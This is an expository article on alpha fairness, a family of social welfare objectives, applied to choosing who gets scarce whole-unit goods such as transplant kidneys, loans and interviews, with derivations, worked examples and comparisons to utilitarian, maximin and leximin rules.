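# Alpha fairness as a criterion for allocating scarce selections

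## The problem of choosing who gets a scarce good

Alpha fairness is a family of objectives for distributing something when there is not enough for everyone. Each objective transforms a measure of how well off each person would be after the decision, then adds up the results. The best decision is the one with the highest sum. The transformation gives more weight to a gain for somebody badly off than to an equal gain for somebody comfortable, and a single non-negative number, alpha, sets the size of that extra weight. When alpha is 0, there is no extra weight and the aim is the largest total well-being. As alpha rises, the objective gets closer to protecting whoever is worst off.

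Engineers have used the alpha-fair family since around 2000 to divide network capacity between data connections, and economists use the same formula to measure income inequality. Its use for selections is more recent. In a selection, each person either gets a whole unit of the good, such as a mortgage, job interview, university place or transplant, or gets nothing.

Surgeons in the United States transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, and more than 90,000 people were still waiting for one, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit that has long helped run the American transplant system. Living donors gave 6,521 of those kidneys, mostly to people they had chosen. The other 21,052 came from people who had died, and these need a policy on who comes first. It could favour the patient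 who would gain the most from the operation, or the patient whose life is going worst without it. Those are often different people, since somebody young and otherwise healthy may gain many more years than somebody older and much sicker.

### Candidates, places and utilities

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, reduce decisions like this to a few quantities. There are n candidates for m places, with m smaller than n. Utility is a number for how well off somebody is, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Each candidate has a baseline utility without the good, b, and a selection benefit, a, which is the change in utility from getting a place. If x is 1 for a candidate who is selected and 0 for one who is not, the candidate's utility is u = b + ax. The selection problem is to choose which m candidates get x = 1.

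The benefit is an expected value, so it accounts for the chance of a bad outcome. Suppose a mortgage would raise a borrower's utility by 6 if she repays it and lower it by 10 if she defaults and loses the house. If she has a 90% chance of repaying, her selection benefit is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4. If the chance is only 50%, the benefit is 3 − 5 = −2, so the loan harms her on average. Chen and colleagues allow negative benefits and give eviction after a failed mortgage as an example. But they require both b and a + b to be above zero, because the formula is undefined for negative utilities at most values of alpha, and undefined at zero when alpha is 1 or more.

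In this model, a candidate's utility depends only on whether that candidate gets a place, which leaves out effects on others, such as the lender's profits or the patient's family. The model also doesn't account for how long candidates have waited, unless waiting affects their utilities. A well-qualified applicant has a stronger claim only to the extent that she would gain more from the place. This makes it hard to represent the view that the best applicant deserves the job regardless of how much she would benefit.

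### Ranking the possible selections

Any selection produces a list of n utilities, one for each candidate, including those who got nothing. To compare selections, a decision maker needs a way to rank these lists. A social welfare function does this by turning each list into one number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The term goes back to a 1938 article by the economist Abram Bergson, who wanted economists to state their value judgments precisely. Choosing the function is a value judgment that data about the candidates cannot settle, because the function determines how large a gain to one person makes up for a given loss to another.

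The simplest objective is the utilitarian one, which maximizes the sum of utilities. In a selection problem, everybody keeps their baseline b whether or not they are selected, so the total is a fixed amount plus the benefits a of the people selected. The baselines therefore don't affect the choice, and maximizing the total means choosing the m candidates with the largest a.

Maximin, at the other end, ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person alone. People often call it Rawlsian, and *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, bases it on the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and other people extended it to cases such as hospital waiting lists and loan books. As a selection rule, maximin also has the practical defect of producing many ties, because it ranks two selections equal if the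 worst-off person's utility is the same under both, even if everybody else does far better under one of them. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

A small case shows how far apart these objectives can be. There are two places and four candidates:

| Candidate | Baseline utility b | Selection benefit a | Utility if selected |
|---|---|---|---|
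| A | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A is the best off to begin with and would also gain the most. D is the worst off and would gain very little. With two places there are only six possible selections, so it's easy to write them all out:

| Who gets the places | Total utility | Utilities from the worst-off up |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 32 | 1, 2, 11, 18 |
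| A and C | 29 | 1, 5, 5, 18 |
| B and C | 27 | 1, 5, 10, 11 |
| A and D | 26.5 | 1.5, 2, 5, 18 |
| B and D | 24.5 | 1.5, 2, 10, 11 |
| C and D | 21.5 | 1.5, 5, 5, 10 |

The utilitarian objective gives the places to A and B, who have the largest benefits, 8 and 6. Maximin ties all three pairs that include D, because the lowest utility is 1.5 if D gets a place and 1 otherwise. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utility, which is 2 if D is paired with A or B and 5 if D is paired with C. It therefore selects C and D, neither of whom the utilitarian objective selects.

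Each answer leaves out facts that many people would want to weigh. Leximin would still give D a place if D's benefit shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, and would still exclude A if A's benefit grew from 8 to 800. The utilitarian objective does not depend on how well off people already are, so the places would go to A and B even if C and D were living in misery, as long as C and D still had the smallest benefits.

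Institutions do not always settle on either a utilitarian criterion or one that gives priority to the worst-off. Intensive-care units adopt rules called *crisis standards of care* when they have too few beds or ventilators. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a paper on triage, describes these rules as more utilitarian when things are bad, with more priority for the worst-off as welfare rises. The paper studies social welfare functions that build in this kind of shift. In alpha fairness, the balance between utilitarianism and priority for the worst-off depends only on alpha, and for a fixed alpha, doubling everyone's utility does not change the ranking of outcomes. If hospitals are right to change their criterion in a crisis, an alpha-fair rule could follow them only by changing alpha.

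### Parity between groups

Much of the debate about fair selection, especially when software screens applicants, is about groups rather than utilities. The usual tests compare rates across groups, and three of them are relevant here.

- Demographic parity holds when each group has the same selection rate.
- Equal opportunity holds when qualified candidates have the same selection rate in each group.
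- Predictive rate parity holds when the same share of those selected is qualified in each group.

Chen and colleagues use the name "equalized odds" for equal opportunity. Other work usually uses that name for a stricter condition, which also requires equal selection rates among the unqualified.

Suppose 40 people apply for 12 places, 20 from each of two groups. Twelve applicants in the first group are qualified, and four in the second are. Selecting six qualified people from the first group, and the four qualified people plus two others from the second, gives both groups a selection rate of 30%, which satisfies demographic parity. But it violates equal opportunity, because only half of the first group's qualified applicants are selected, compared with all of the second group's. It also violates predictive rate parity, because everyone selected from the first group is qualified, but only four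 of the six selected from the second are.

Selecting nine qualified people from the first group and three from the second gives places to three quarters of the qualified applicants in each group and to nobody unqualified. Equal opportunity and predictive rate parity therefore both hold, but the selection rates are 45% and 15%.

People usually learn whether someone was qualified only afterwards, from whether the borrower repaid, the interview led to a job, or the parolee stayed out of trouble. This makes equal opportunity hard to check, because it requires knowing how many of the rejected applicants were qualified, and a bank cannot see whether someone it turned down would have repaid. Chen and colleagues make a more basic objection to all of the parity measures, which is that they count selections and rejections the same way regardless of whether a rejection is a minor annoyance or a disaster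 for the person rejected.

### Where the family comes from

The formula came from fields that had little to do with selections. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people who could both gain from a deal should each expect to get from it. He set conditions for a reasonable answer and showed that they require the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains, measured from what each would have with no deal. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, which is the member of the family with alpha = 1, now known as proportional fairness. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson wanted a measure of income inequality that would stay the same if every income were multiplied by the same factor. As Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) recount in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, this requirement led him to a power function of income, with a parameter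 for the degree of aversion to inequality. It is the alpha-fair formula with incomes in place of utilities. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, but Atkinson found out only after a journal had accepted his own paper. The same kind of problem arose in computer networks, where connections compete for the capacity of shared links. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, worked out algorithms that bring the connections to proportionally fair rates. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, added the exponent alpha to that criterion and proved that the resulting rates approach the max-min fair ones as alpha grows without limit. They wanted a compromise because max-min fairness gives absolute priority to fairness, and under it a connection that crosses several congested links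 can take up more of the network than the others do.

The goods shared out in all of this work were divisible or at least open to compromise, such as money, data rates and the terms of a deal. (Nash did allow for a deal that could benefit only one person, and suggested that the two might then agree to leave it to chance.) Chen and colleagues applied the family to loans and interviews, which come in whole units, to ask when the selection with the highest welfare also shows parity between groups. Nash multiplied gains, but they had to count each candidate's whole utility, including the baseline, because with fewer places than candidates somebody always gains nothing, and the product of the gains would be zero no matter who got the places. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) covers the case where claimants arrive one at a time and each decision is final, as may happen in disaster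 relief. It goes back to counting gains without a baseline, which works because the good in its model is divisible, so everybody can get a little.

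## How the objective is defined and what alpha changes

For an outcome in which n people have the utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the alpha-fair objective is

W = (u₁^(1 − alpha) + u₂^(1 − alpha) + … + uₙ^(1 − alpha)) / (1 − alpha), when alpha is not 1

W = log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ, when alpha is 1

Alpha can be 0 or any positive number, and log is the natural logarithm. In a selection problem, u is b + a for a candidate who gets a place and b for one who doesn't.

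W is a sum with one term for each person, and each term depends only on that person's utility, u. The term has the same form for everyone, so W would stay the same if two people swapped utilities. Alpha sets the shape of the term. When alpha = 0, the term is u itself and W is total utility. When alpha = 0.5, the term is 2√u, so raising a person's utility from 1 to 4 adds 2 to W, and raising it from 4 to 9 adds another 2. When alpha = 2, the term is −1/u.

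That minus sign comes from dividing by 1 − alpha, which equals −1 at alpha = 2. Without the division, the term would be 1/u, which falls as a person becomes better off, so maximizing the sum would make people as badly off as possible. Dividing by −1 gives −1/u, which rises towards zero as u grows. W is therefore negative whenever alpha is above 1, which is harmless because only the order of the outcomes matters.

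The first formula is undefined at alpha = 1, where u^(1 − alpha) is 1 for everybody and the divisor is zero. Subtracting 1/(1 − alpha) from each person's term when alpha is not 1 shifts W by the same amount for every outcome, so it changes no ranking. The term becomes (u^(1 − alpha) − 1)/(1 − alpha), which approaches log u as alpha approaches 1 from either side, so the logarithm is used at alpha = 1. For u = 5, the new term is 1.746 at alpha = 0.9, 1.622 at 0.99 and 1.597 at 1.01, and log 5 is 1.609.

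### What a small gain is worth

A small gain in one person's utility u raises W by about the gain times a weight, which is the slope of that person's term. Differentiating u^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha) gives a weight of u^(−alpha). At alpha = 1 the term is log u, and its slope, 1/u, fits the same formula. If u is 1% higher, the weight is about alpha percent lower.

Now suppose person i gains a small amount and person j, who is better off, loses some. The gain adds uᵢ^(−alpha) to W per unit, and the loss takes away uⱼ^(−alpha) per unit. The two cancel if j loses (uⱼ/uᵢ)^alpha units for each unit that i gains. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, read alpha in this way, as the setting for how much priority the less advantaged person gets. For utilities of 5 and 10, the ratio is 2^alpha:

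| alpha | Weight at utility 5 | Weight at utility 10 | Offsetting loss per unit gained, for small changes | Offsetting loss if the worse-off person goes from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.00001 | 32 | 4.27 |

The last two columns differ because the ratio is exact only for tiny changes. Someone with a utility of 10 can't lose 32. As the better-off person loses utility, their weight rises, so a full unit for the worse-off person justifies a loss smaller than the ratio. The loss in the last column stays below 5 however large alpha gets, because a loss of 5 would leave the two people with 6 and 5 instead of 5 and 10, which is worse at every alpha. The difference matters for selections, where utilities change by the whole benefit of a loan or a transplant.

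The ratio also depends only on how many times better off one person is than the other. Utilities of 50 and 100 give the same trade-off as 5 and 10, but adding 10 to both changes it, so the result depends on where zero is set on the utility scale.

For any alpha above 0, the ratio is greater than 1 when j is better off than i, so moving a little utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with nothing lost on the way, raises W. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton condition. In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun asked how much loss people would accept in such a transfer. He had readers imagine taking $4,000 from a family with $45,000 and carrying it in a leaky bucket to four families with $5,000 each, who would share what was left. Okun would have accepted a leak of up to 60%, which leaves $400 for each poor family. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters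 on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, apply the formula to his answer, with incomes in place of utilities, and get an alpha of about 0.43. The ratio for small changes gives nearly the same alpha, 0.42, because the rich family has nine times the income and 9^0.42 is about 2.5, the number of dollars taken for each dollar that arrives. With alpha = 2, the ratio would be 81, and someone with that view would accept a leak of almost 99 cents in the dollar.

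People can also state the weights directly. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise a person's life satisfaction by one point from various levels on a scale of 0 to 10. With the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100, the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49, and they estimated alpha at 0.48. A curve with that alpha, starting from 100, also ends at 49, but it fits less well in between. For the step from 6 to 7, the median answer was 69 and the curve gives 59. The stated weights fell fairly evenly along the scale, whereas u^(−alpha) falls fastest at the bottom.

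### The same ranking written as an average

W has awkward units. At alpha = 2, utilities of 5 and 10 give W = −0.3, and it's hard to know what to make of that. An equivalent form gives a number on the same scale as the utilities:

M = ((u₁^(1 − alpha) + … + uₙ^(1 − alpha)) / n)^(1/(1 − alpha))

M is the utility level that would leave W unchanged if everyone had it. It is a power mean of the utilities, and at alpha = 1 it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n utilities. For utilities of 5 and 10, M is 7.5 at alpha = 0, 7.07 at alpha = 1, 6.67 at alpha = 2 and 5.86 at alpha = 5.

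For a fixed number of people, M and W rank outcomes the same way. When alpha is below 1, M is W multiplied by a positive constant and then raised to the positive power 1/(1 − alpha), which preserves the order. When alpha is above 1, the constant and the power are both negative, so each step reverses the order and the original ranking is restored. At alpha = 1, M is e^(W/n), which rises with W.

Atkinson built his inequality index from M, which for incomes he called the equally distributed equivalent. It is the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The Atkinson index is 1 − M/(mean income), the share of total income that a society could give up in return for perfect equality without losing welfare. In the example from Gaspar and colleagues, one family has $45,000 and another $5,000, so the mean is $25,000. With alpha = 0.5, M is $20,000 and the index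 is 0.2. With alpha = 2, M is $9,000 and the index is 0.64.

Equivalently, M equals the mean multiplied by 1 minus the index. Creedy (2021) uses this form in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* to express the trade-off between total income and its distribution. If the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, for instance, mean income has to rise by about 7% to keep M unchanged. Maximizing the alpha-fair objective is therefore the same as maximizing mean utility after a deduction for inequality. It differs from minimizing the index, because the index is zero even when everybody is equally badly off.

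The effect of alpha depends on how far apart the distributions are. Gaspar and colleagues calculated M for the incomes of 139 countries in 2015. Mean income per person was $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. M was still higher for the United States at alpha = 0.5 ($20,880 versus $17,470), but higher for Sweden at alpha = 1.5 ($15,478 versus $14,404).

An alpha that suits incomes may not suit utilities. Layard and Oparina point out that economists usually put extra weight on poor people's income because a dollar adds more to a poor person's utility, while the utilities themselves are weighted equally. If utility were the logarithm of income, for example, alpha = 0 applied to utilities would be the same as alpha = 1 applied to incomes. In a selection problem, the utilities should already reflect that a loan or a job does more for some people than for others, and alpha adds a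 further priority on top of that.

Notation for this family varies. Economists often write epsilon for alpha. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) uses the exponent q = 1 − alpha, so q = 1 gives the utilitarian objective, q = 0 gives the product of utilities, and the limit as q goes to minus infinity gives the minimum. *Fair Influence Maximization* (Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) uses alpha for that exponent, so a smaller alpha there means more concern for the worst-off.

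### Below and above alpha = 1

Suppose two people could both have a utility of 4, or one could have 1 and the other x. The unequal outcome has a higher W only if x is above 7 at alpha = 0, 9 at alpha = 0.5, 16 at alpha = 1 and about 27 at alpha = 1.2. When alpha is 1.5 or more, W is higher with 4 each, however large x is.

The reason is that alpha determines how each person's term is bounded. When alpha is below 1, a term can't fall below zero but can grow without limit, so a big enough gain to other people can make up for leaving somebody close to zero utility. When alpha is above 1, a term can't rise above zero but falls without limit as utility approaches zero. Other people's gains can then add only a limited amount to W, so they can't always make up for one very low utility. At alpha = 1, the term is the logarithm of utility, which has no limit in either direction, and doubling one person's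 utility always makes up for halving another's.

The average form gives a precise limit. Let alpha be above 1, and let v be the lowest utility in an outcome. The sum inside M contains the term v^(1 − alpha), and all the other terms are positive, so the mean of the terms is at least v^(1 − alpha)/n. Raising both sides to the negative power 1/(1 − alpha) reverses the inequality, which leaves

v ≤ M ≤ v × n^(1/(alpha − 1))

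The lower limit holds because an average can't be smaller than its smallest value. With two people and alpha = 2, M is at most twice the lowest utility. In the example above, this maximum is 2, so no value of x could match 4 each.

In larger groups, alpha must be well above 1 before the lowest utility limits M this tightly. With 100 people, M can be up to 100 times the lowest utility at alpha = 2, about 3.2 times at alpha = 5 and 1.1 times at alpha = 50. With a long list of candidates, an alpha of 1.1 is still close to proportional fairness in practice.

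### Why a large alpha leads to maximin and leximin

The same limit proves that alpha fairness turns into maximin. Take two outcomes, P and Q, for the same n people. Say the lowest utility is p in P and q in Q, with p greater than q. The average M is at least p for P, and at most q × n^(1/(alpha − 1)) for Q. As alpha grows, the exponent 1/(alpha − 1) shrinks to zero, so the factor n^(1/(alpha − 1)) shrinks to 1 and the ceiling for Q falls below p. Solving for alpha, P is certain to rank higher once

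alpha > 1 + log n / log(p/q)

If there are 100 people and the lowest utility is 6 in P and 5 in Q, any alpha above 26.3 is enough to rank P above Q, whatever the other 99 people get. A much smaller alpha is often enough, because this threshold covers even the case where everyone else in Q has very high utility.

If two outcomes have the same lowest utility, maximin ranks them equally, but the alpha-fair objective generally doesn't. W is a sum, so the two equal terms cancel, and the comparison depends on the remaining n − 1 people. If their lowest utilities also match, those terms cancel too, and so on up to the first pair that differs, where the argument above applies. Leximin compares outcomes in exactly this way. If every pair matches, leximin and the alpha-fair objective both rank the outcomes equally.

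So each pair of outcomes has a threshold above which the alpha-fair and leximin rankings agree. If there are finitely many outcomes, one threshold is the largest, and any alpha above it gives the leximin ranking of the whole set. Selection problems meet this condition because there are finitely many ways to choose m people out of n. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove the same equivalence for the problem of choosing a limited number of peer leaders to spread information through a community, for example about landslide risks.

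A finite threshold for alpha can still be very large. If the lowest utilities are 5.01 and 5 and there are 100 people, it is about 2,300. An ordinary computer rounds 5^(−2,300) to zero, so sorting the utilities and comparing them directly is a better way to apply leximin. If the options form a continuum, with arbitrarily small differences between them, there may be no finite threshold. The best outcome then approaches the maximin one as alpha grows, but may not reach it.

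### Mo and Walrand's condition and their network

Mo and Walrand worked with a continuum of this kind, since the capacity of a network link can be split in any proportion. They defined alpha fairness through a test on a proposed allocation. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the data rates that an allocation gives to n connections. The allocation is alpha-fair if the network can carry it and if, for every other set of rates y₁, …, yₙ that the network can carry,

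(y₁ − x₁)/x₁^alpha + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ^alpha ≤ 0

Mo and Walrand also allowed a separate importance weight for each connection, which is 1 for everyone here. The numerators are the gains and losses from switching to y, and each is multiplied by the marginal weight x^(−alpha). An allocation passes the test if no switch has a positive weighted total. When alpha = 1, each fraction is a proportional change, so the test is Kelly's original definition of proportional fairness, which requires that no switch have total proportional gains greater than its total proportional losses.

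Mo and Walrand proved that the allocation passing this test is the one that maximizes W. Suppose first that x passes the test. Each person's term in W bends downwards, so it never rises above its tangent line at x, and switching to any y changes W by no more than the weighted total in the test. That total is never positive, so no switch can raise W. Now suppose x fails the test, so that some y has a positive total. Moving the rates a very small part of the way from x towards y would then raise W, so x does not maximize W.

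They illustrate the choice between fairness criteria with a network of two links and three connections. One long connection crosses both links, and two short connections use one link each. Suppose each link has a capacity of 1. At the best allocation both links are full, so if the long connection has the rate x, each short one has 1 − x. Raising x a little adds x^(−alpha) to W and takes away (1 − x)^(−alpha) twice, once for each short connection. For any alpha above 0, these balance when (1 − x)/x = 2^(1/alpha), which gives

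x = 1/(1 + 2^(1/alpha))

| alpha | Long connection | Each short connection | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 1.586 |
| No limit on alpha | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At alpha = 0 the objective is the total rate, 2 − x, which is highest when the long connection gets nothing, because each unit of data it sends displaces two units from the short connections. At alpha = 1 the long connection gets half the rate of a short one, and since it uses two links, all three connections take up the same amount of capacity. As alpha grows without limit, all three rates approach 0.5, the max-min fair allocation, but they are not equal at any finite alpha.

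According to *Fluid model for a network operating under a fair bandwidth-sharing policy*, setting alpha = 2 and weighting each connection by 1 divided by the square of its round-trip time gives a version of a known law for the throughput of TCP, the Internet's standard transmission protocol.

If all three connections shared a single link, every alpha above 0 would give each a third of the capacity. Alpha changes the allocation only when it takes more capacity to help one recipient than another, as it does with the long connection.

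Mo and Walrand's test does not carry over to goods that come in whole units. Suppose there is one place and two candidates, each with a utility of 1 without it and 4 with it. At alpha = 1, giving the place to either candidate maximizes W. But testing utilities of 4 and 1 against the alternative of 1 and 4 gives −3/4 + 3/1 = 2.25, which is positive, so the first choice fails, and by symmetry so does the second. The proof that the maximum passes the test relied on moving a small part of the way towards the alternative, which is impossible here because a place cannot be divided. W can still be maximized, and Chen and colleagues define alpha fairness for selections as maximizing W.

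## Which candidates an alpha-fair rule selects

With 100 candidates and 20 places there are about 5 × 10^20 possible selections, far too many to compute W for each one. Chen and colleagues prove that scoring each candidate and choosing those with the highest scores gives the selection with the highest W.

### One score per candidate

Start from the outcome in which nobody gets a place. Each candidate then has the baseline utility b, and adds b^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha) to W. Giving one of them a place replaces that term with (a + b)^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha) and leaves everyone else's term alone. The change in W is the candidate's welfare gain:

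welfare gain = ((a + b)^(1 − alpha) − b^(1 − alpha)) / (1 − alpha), when alpha is not 1

welfare gain = log(a + b) − log b, when alpha is 1

So W for any selection is the value of W with nobody selected, plus the welfare gains of the people selected. The first part is the same for every selection, so a decision maker maximizes W by selecting the m people with the largest welfare gains. When candidates tie for the last place, any choice among them is optimal. This result is Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1.

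A candidate's score depends only on alpha and the candidate's own a and b, so new applicants can push someone below the cutoff but can't change the order of two people already on the list. If another place opens up, it goes to the next person on the list and nobody loses theirs. The procedure needs the whole list at the start, because if candidates arrive one at a time, the decision maker doesn't know where the cutoff will fall.

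At alpha = 0, the welfare gain is a, the selection benefit. At alpha = 1, it is log(1 + a/b), so the places go to the people whose utility would rise by the largest percentage. A benefit of 3 for someone with a baseline of 2 counts as much as a benefit of 15 for someone with a baseline of 10.

The welfare gain has the same sign as a at every alpha, so it is negative for anyone selection would harm. Theorem 1 assumes that exactly m people get places. If fewer than m would benefit, filling every place means harming somebody, and a decision maker who may leave places empty should stop selecting when the gains reach zero. Even a high alpha does not justify giving a badly off person a loan that will probably end in eviction. In one version of the group model that Chen and colleagues build on the theorem, selection would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, and that third stays unselected however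 large alpha gets.

### The four candidates again

In the earlier example, four candidates compete for two places. A has a baseline of 10 and a benefit of 8, B has 5 and 6, C has 2 and 3, and D has 1 and 0.5. Their welfare gains are:

| alpha | A | B | C | D | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | A and B |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.64 | 0.45 | A and B |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.788 | 0.916 | 0.405 | B and C |
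| 1.5 | 0.161 | 0.291 | 0.520 | 0.367 | C and D |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.109 | 0.300 | 0.333 | C and D |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because the units of W change with alpha.

The selection changes twice. C's gain passes A's at an alpha of about 0.69, and D's passes B's at about 1.37:

| alpha | Who gets the places | Total utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | A and B | 32 | 1 |
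| From 0.69 to 1.37 | B and C | 27 | 1 |
| Above 1.37 | C and D | 21.5 | 1.5 |

At an alpha of 0.69, total utility falls by 5 and C's utility rises from 2 to 5. The lowest utility stays at 1 because it belongs to D, who still has no place. Someone who judged fairness only by the worst-off person would see this change as a pure loss. At 1.37, total utility falls by another 5.5 and D's utility rises from 1 to 1.5.

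The pair A and C doesn't win at any alpha, although its total of 29 is higher than the total for B and C. As alpha rises, B's gain passes A's just below 0.5, well before C's gain passes A's, so A is the first to lose its place.

Once a worse-off candidate overtakes a better-off one as alpha rises, she stays ahead at every higher alpha. A candidate's welfare gain is the area under the curve u^(−alpha) between b and a + b. If the better-off candidate's benefit is no larger, the worse-off one has the larger gain at every alpha above 0. If the better-off candidate's benefit is larger, any stretch of the utility scale that both would cross adds the same area to each gain and cancels out. This leaves a lower stretch for the worse-off candidate and a higher stretch for the other. Raising alpha makes the curve steeper, which increases the lower area relative to the higher one.

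By an alpha of about 1.88, all six pairs of candidates in the example have switched order, and the ranking is D, C, B, A, the reverse of the utilitarian one. Leximin selects C and D, so in this case any alpha above 1.37 gives the same selection as leximin. The general formula for when the two must agree, 1 + log n / log(p/q), gives a higher value here, 4.42, because it has to cover much less favourable cases.

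### Very large alpha and very small benefits

When alpha is above 1, the welfare gain is easier to read as

(b^(1 − alpha) − (a + b)^(1 − alpha)) / (alpha − 1)

For anyone who benefits, the second term becomes negligible relative to the first as alpha grows, so the gain depends almost entirely on the baseline. The ratio of two candidates' gains is then roughly the inverse ratio of their baselines raised to the power alpha − 1, which grows without limit in favour of the lower baseline. At alpha = 5, D's gain is already more than 500 times B's. For very large alpha, the rule therefore selects the people who would benefit in order from lowest baseline to highest, and the size of the benefit only breaks ties. Those whom selection would harm come last, starting with whoever would be best off after the harm.

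The formula also limits how much a better-off person's benefit can count. With alpha above 1, the welfare gain stays below b^(1 − alpha)/(alpha − 1), however large a is. At alpha = 2, the limit for A is 0.1, which is less than B's gain of 0.109, so A would rank behind B, C and D even with a benefit of a million.

One objection is that the size of the benefit should matter. A rule like this would give a kidney to the sickest patient, who would gain a week of life, over a slightly less sick patient who would gain ten years. In the example, leximin would pick D even for a benefit of 0.01, and so would the alpha-fair rule once alpha passes about 3.25. The total would then be 21.01 instead of 27.

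A supporter of leximin could accept this and say that the worst-off person's claim comes first even when little can be done for her, but I expect few hospitals would agree.

The usual reply is to choose a moderate alpha. Chen and Hooker start from the intuition that people in greatest need should get some priority, "but not at unlimited cost". How well a moderate alpha achieves this is easiest to see from the smallest benefit that would get D a place, with the other three candidates unchanged:

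| alpha | Benefit D needs | Who loses a place to D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | B |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | A |
| 1 | 1.2 | B |
| 2 | 0.12 | B |
| 3 | 0.016 | B |
| 5 | 0.0004 | B |

At alpha = 1, D needs a fifth of B's benefit because D's baseline is a fifth of B's. That priority seems defensible. At alpha = 2, which is not an unusual value, a benefit of 0.12 beats a benefit of 6, and many people will think that gives too much priority.

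The reply also depends on the baselines. D's baseline is one fifth of B's. But if a candidate had a baseline of 0.01, a benefit of 0.02 would triple her utility, and at alpha = 1 she would rank ahead of everyone in the example. So a moderate alpha avoids the problem only when no baseline is close to zero, which partly depends on where the decision maker puts zero on the utility scale.

Another option is to limit directly how much total utility is given up for fairness. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes a rule that Williams and Cookson proposed for two people, which follows maximin until that sacrifices too much total utility, then switches to maximizing the total. In a later version by Hooker and Williams, people whose utility is within a fixed distance of the lowest get priority. That distance is in units of utility, which may make it easier to discuss than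 alpha. However, among the people within that distance, only the lowest utility affects the result, so the others can be pushed down to that level without reducing measured welfare. Chen and Hooker replace maximin with leximin to fix this.

### When one selection changes another's gain

Theorem 1 assumes that each selection changes only the selected person's utility, which is not always true. Suppose a town wants to train two residents to pass on safety information and reach as many of six people as possible. P and S would each reach persons 2, 3, 4 and 5, Q would reach 1, 2 and 3, and R would reach 4, 5 and 6. P and S score highest when scored separately, but together they would reach only four people, whereas Q and R would reach all six.

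A greedy algorithm does better. At each step, it picks the candidate who would add the most to those already chosen. Here it picks P (or S), then Q or R, and reaches five people. The best pair, Q and R, reaches all six. The algorithm misses this pair because P (or S) is the best single candidate and it never reverses a choice.

The greedy result is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%, when the objective is non-negative, monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding a person never lowers the objective, and submodular means that a person adds no more to a larger selection than to a smaller one it contains.

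Rahmattalabi and colleagues applied alpha fairness to choosing peer leaders in a social network. Each newly informed person passes the information to each contact with a fixed probability, 25% in their experiments. A community's utility is the expected share of its members who hear the information, so inequality within a community doesn't count. They measure utility by community because some isolated individuals are very hard to reach. Each community's term in the alpha-fair objective is weighted by the community's size. They prove that the objective is monotone and submodular, and use the greedy algorithm.

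Their case study is Sitka, a town in Alaska with frequent landslides. They used voter lists and interviews with residents to identify 5,940 people in 16 communities, grouped by age, political views and how long they had lived there. The communities ranged from 112 to 693 members. Mapping everyone's real contacts was impractical, so they simulated networks with connection rates estimated from the interviews. They varied the number of peer leaders from 2% to 10% of the population and alpha from 0.5 to 10 (their own exponent runs from 0.5 down to −9).

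They measured the utility gap, the difference between the shares reached in the best-reached and worst-reached communities, and the loss in total reach compared with ignoring fairness. Depending on alpha, the gap ranged from 26% down to 4%, and the loss from 5% up to 36%. At the high end of alpha, the gap was about as small as under maximin, which lost more than 40% in some cases. Both the loss and the sensitivity to alpha make sense because some communities had few connections, so reaching them used up many leaders.

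In experiments on other simulated networks, the loss depended much more on how unequally connected the communities were (up to 25%) than on differences in their size (less than 4%).

The Sitka results are limited because the networks are simulated and the 63% guarantee doesn't cover most of the values of alpha that produced the smallest gaps. When alpha is above 1, every term of W is negative, and with no leaders W is minus infinity, so "63% of the maximum" has no useful meaning. *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states its own guarantee only for exponents, and therefore values of alpha, between 0 and 1. The greedy algorithm may still work well at alpha = 10, but that has to be tested empirically.

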